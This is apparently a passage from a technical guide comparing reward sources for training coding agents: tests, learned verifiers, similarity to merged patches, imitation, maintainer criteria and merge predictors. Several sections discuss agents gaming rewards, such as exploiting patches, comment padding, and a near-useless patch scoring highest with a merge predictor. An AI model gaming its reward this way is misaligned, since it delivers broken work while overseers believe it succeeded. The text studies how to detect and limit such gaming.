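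After stopping, the developer can return to the last version of the agent that did well with the panel, add the exploiting patches to the predictor's training data as bad examples, and repeat the acceptance test before continuing.

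## Choosing between merge prediction and other sources of reward

A merge predictor needs so much checking during training that a developer should first consider the alternatives. Some of these use the same pull request records but don't predict merge decisions. The alternatives measure different things, so a developer may want to combine several.

### Running the tests

The most direct alternative is to apply the patch, run a set of tests and reward the agent if they pass. In training tasks built from past pull requests, the tests usually come from the pull request that fixed the issue, and the agent doesn't see them while it works.

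The main drawback of using tests as the reward is the setup. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* that building a test environment for one issue takes a person about 7 minutes, even with help from a language model. Reinforcement learning may also need to run hundreds of these environments at once (eight patches for each of 64 issues makes 512), and they tend to crash under the load. A time limit stops patches that loop forever, but it can also fail a good patch if the test suite is slow.

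Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check, and METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed. A failed test is still good evidence against a patch, whoever wrote it. For a new issue, nobody has written the hidden tests yet, so a developer choosing among patches has to use the project's existing tests and any that the agent writes to reproduce the bug.

### Predicting the test results

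A verifier can learn from past test results and then score new patches without running them. SWE-RM, released in December 2025, is a language model that estimates whether an agent's run solved the issue. Using it to choose among runs raised the success rate of the agent Qwen3-Coder-Flash on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%. In reinforcement learning, combining its score with test results added 3 points. One likely reason is that tests give all passing patches the same reward and all failing patches the same reward, while a learned score can distinguish between patches within each group.

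Newer agents seem to benefit less. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, compared several ways of picking one of eight runs for each SWE-bench Verified task. These are some of the success rates:

| Choice made by | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| OpenHands' critic with rubrics | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| SWE-RM | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| A perfect judge | 76.2% | 78.6% |

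SWE-RM gained about 3 points, roughly a fifth of the possible improvement, and OpenHands' critic gained nothing. Yao and colleagues note that learned critics can be sensitive to changes in the agent and its tools, so a developer should expect to retrain one for each new agent.

Xu and colleagues built a different kind of verifier, called R4P. It takes the issue and a group of four patches, without any record of how the agent wrote them. It writes out its reasoning and then lists the patches it considers correct. During training, its own reward is the fraction of the four patches it judges correctly, so three correct verdicts give a reward of 0.75. Comparing patches can provide context that a single patch lacks. For example, if three patches for the 29 February crash edit the calendar module and the fourth edits only the parser, the difference may indicate that the fourth is incomplete. The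 drawback is that the verdict on a patch can depend on which other patches are in its group.

R4P correctly judged 72.2% of patches by four agents, more than OpenAI's o3 did. But only 30% of the patches that Xu and colleagues collected for training were correct, so before they balanced the data, rejecting every patch would have been right 70% of the time. A training run gives more useful evidence. An agent rewarded only by R4P solved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, about 10 percentage points more than before training, and 32.8% when R4P also chose among its patches. R4P takes less than a second per patch, about 50 times faster than testing.

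Since both verifiers learn from test results, they also learn to approve patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject. A merge predictor's labels are closer to what maintainers want, but much noisier.

### Comparing with the merged patch

If maintainers have already merged a fix for an issue, a developer can reward the agent for writing something similar. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used this reward:

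$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ \text{similarity to the merged patch} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A standard Python tool computes the similarity between two texts. It finds the longest run of characters they share, repeats the search on either side of that run, and returns $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the total length of both texts. The result is between 0 and 1.

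Suppose the merged fix for the 29 February crash contains the line `if is_leap(year):`. To keep the arithmetic short, the table scores single lines instead of whole patches:

| Candidate line | $M$ | $T$ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if is_leap(year):` | 17 | 34 | 1.00 |
| `if is_leap(month):` | 13 | 35 | 0.74 |
| `if monthrange(year, 2)[1] == 29:` | 11 | 49 | 0.45 |

The second line is a bug. The third is correct, because it checks whether February has 29 days that year, but it shares less text with the merged line than the second does. If these two were the agent's only candidates, training would make the bug more probable. The reward penalises valid alternatives because it treats one accepted solution as the only right answer.

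It works better in practice than this example suggests. Wei and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 for 1,600 steps, after which it solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. That figure also depends heavily on selection, since they generated 500 patches for each issue and used tests to help choose which one to submit.

The similarity reward needs no test environments, so a developer can use it on projects whose code is hard to run. It is also harder to game than a merge predictor. Padding a patch with extra comments usually lowers its score, because the comments increase $T$ but rarely $M$. But a developer can't use the reward to choose among patches for a new issue, because there is no merged patch to compare them with.

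### Imitating merged requests

Developers can also train a model to reproduce merged changes, without scoring its attempts. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, a study from February 2026, started with 16.4 million pull requests and kept about 3.1 million. The researchers removed requests by bots, requests that didn't change any source code, and 4 million that were unmerged or not approved. A merge predictor would need such unmerged or unapproved requests to learn what maintainers reject. The researchers turned each remaining request into a set of search-and-replace edits and checked that these reproduced the merged code exactly. For training, they used 2 million requests that each changed at most five source files, with no more than 2,000 from any one repository.

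A 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on merged pull requests solved 12.3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than the standard instruction-tuned model. This gain can't all be credited to the pull requests, because a second training stage used 75,082 examples of finding the right file, finding the right lines and writing the patch, taken from datasets of tasks with tests.

Merged requests contain only changed files, so a model trained on them can learn to edit every file it is given. Wei and colleagues encountered this problem and added relevant but unchanged files. The second stage in the 2026 study served the same purpose, using files and code regions that looked relevant but needed no edits.

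Training an agent to imitate merged patches gives it no score to exploit. But the agent never learns which of its own patches are bad, and it copies the flaws of merged patches along with their strengths.

### Criteria written by maintainers

The most detailed alternative is to have maintainers write down what they would require of a patch. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, did this for a benchmark called FrontierCode. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, along with a list of criteria for each task. A patch goes through several kinds of check:

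| What is checked | How | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Run the maintainer's tests, which a language model can adapt to different function names | The tests pass |
| Build, style and existing features | Run the project's own commands | They finish without an error |
| The agent's tests | Run them on the original, broken code | They fail |
| Scope | Compare the changed files and lines with set limits | The patch stays within them |
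| Code quality | Have a language model review the patch against a written instruction | Its score reaches a threshold |

The maintainer marks each criterion as either a blocker, which a patch must meet to be merged, or a non-blocker, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria. For example, if the blockers have a total weight of 6 and the non-blockers 4, a patch that meets every blocker and non-blockers with a total weight of 3 scores 9/10.

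These criteria can catch problems that ordinary tests miss. One task was to move all of a C++ program's warnings into a new logging function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program behaved correctly, but the lines would end up in different places if someone later changed where the function writes. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

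Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, keeps this method but has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many criteria test thoroughness, for instance whether an agent that is told about a bug in one function also fixes the same bug in a similar function. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. The open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These are average scores, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge, since an acceptable patch can lose points on non-blockers.

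In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged. Some differences may exist because the maintainers changed the task, but Cognition reports that its reviews often found missed edge cases in the merged code and, in one case, a security hole. A reward for similarity to merged patches, or a model trained to imitate them, would treat those flaws as correct.

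Written criteria have gaps too, and an agent in training could find them. To look for gaps, Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch. The author then wrote a valid patch that differed from the reference solution, to check that the criteria weren't too rigid. A developer can run both checks on any reward, including a merge predictor.

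The main obstacle to using FrontierCode for training rewards is the labor it requires. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, so the 150 tasks of the first version took at least 6,000 hours. Cognition also keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them. FrontierCode is therefore suited to evaluating agents rather than training them, but its method can be adapted to take less work. A developer can write a project's general rules once, such as "every bug fix needs a test", and have a language model write the criteria for each task.

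Yao and colleagues tried the second part of this. They gave a language model earlier runs with known test results and had it write criteria describing what successful runs did differently. A 9-billion-parameter agent trained on these criteria solved 51.6% of its test tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on test results. Training also used about half as many tokens, because runs could be scored before they finished. However, the two kinds of reward agreed on only 60–65% of pairs of runs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Criteria like these describe what passes tests, so only maintainers can supply the rules that tests leave out.

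### Eight patches for one crash

Tests, written criteria and a merge predictor can work in sequence. Suppose an agent writes eight patches for the 29 February crash. The project has two blockers, which are that every fix needs a test and that a patch must not touch unrelated files. The merge scores are invented:

| Patch | What it does | Tests | Blockers | Merge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds a note that 29 February is unsupported | fail | – | 0.93 |
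| B | Accepts 29 February in every year | fail | – | 0.81 |
| C | Changes 29 February to 1 March | fail | – | 0.77 |
| D | Fixes the bug but adds no test | pass | fail | 0.88 |
| E | Fixes the bug and reformats 14 other files | pass | fail | 0.35 |
| F | Fixes the bug with a new leap-year function; adds a test | pass | pass | 0.72 |
| G | Fixes the bug with the library's existing leap-year function; adds a test | pass | pass | 0.79 |
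| H | Same as G, with different variable names | pass | pass | 0.78 |

By itself, the merge predictor would select A, which fixes nothing. After the tests remove A, B and C, it would select D. It selects G only after the criteria remove D and E. A maintainer would probably prefer G because it doesn't duplicate a function the library already has.

When the predictor runs last, its mistakes can only affect the choice among patches that have already passed every other step. Running it first would reduce testing, because the developer could test only its top few patches, but the top three (A, D and B) all fail a later step.

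### When the merge predictor adds information

The predictor is useful at the end only if the remaining patches differ in something that maintainers care about and the earlier steps missed. F and G differ in this way, but G and H don't, and their gap of 0.01 is probably noise.

A predictor can do well on all eight patches without being able to make this last choice. Suppose four of the eight fail the tests, two pass but would be rejected by maintainers, and two are acceptable. Suppose also that the predictor always scores passing patches above failing ones but orders the passing ones at random. Each acceptable patch forms a pair with each of the six others, which makes 12 pairs. The predictor gets the 8 pairs with a failing patch right and, on average, half of the other 4, so its within-task AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. On the four passing patches alone, its AUC is 0.5. A developer should therefore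 repeat the acceptance test using only patches that pass the tests and meet the blockers.

Even a useful predictor may add little. Suppose that in 30% of tasks, two patches remain and maintainers would accept only one. A predictor with an AUC of 0.6 on these pairs picks the right patch 60% of the time instead of 50%, which raises the overall success rate by 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points. With an AUC of 0.52, the gain would be 0.6 points, probably too small to justify building the predictor.

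If maintainers would be equally happy with any of the remaining patches, ranking them with the predictor only adds bias, because the order then reflects things like patch size or resemblance to code by established contributors. A developer can detect this by also ranking the patches by number of changed lines. If the two rankings are nearly the same and maintainers' choices don't follow them, the developer should drop the final ranking step.

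This bias does little harm in best-of-n selection, where any of the remaining patches would do, but it builds up in reinforcement learning. The developer can limit the effect by giving the predictor only a small part of the reward:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails the tests | 0 |
| Passes the tests but fails a blocker | 0.5 |
| Passes both | 1 + 0.1 × merge probability |

G then receives 1.079 and F receives 1.072, while A's merge score of 0.93 adds nothing to its reward. The 0.5 lets the agent learn from tasks where none of its patches meets every blocker. The training algorithm shouldn't divide by the standard deviation here, because that would undo the small weight whenever all eight patches pass both steps.

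### Which source suits which use

| Source | Reranking patches | Filtering training data | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Good for removing failures, if tests exist | Good, where the code can be run | Good as the main reward |
| Verifiers trained on test results | Useful when tests can't be run; gains are small on newer agents | Usable after checking the threshold on the agent's own patches | Useful alongside tests; riskier alone |
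| Similarity to the merged patch | Unsuitable, since a new issue has no merged patch | Poor, because it discards valid alternatives | Usable for past issues whose code is hard to run |
| Imitation of merged requests | Unsuitable, since it gives no score | Supplies training examples but doesn't filter the agent's own runs | Useful as preparation, before any reward |
| Maintainers' written criteria | Good after tests | Good, if the checks are cheap | Good alongside tests, once people have searched for loopholes |
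| Merge predictor | Last step only, if it beats chance on the remaining patches | Only among patches for the same task; observed outcomes are better | At most a small bonus for patches that pass everything else |
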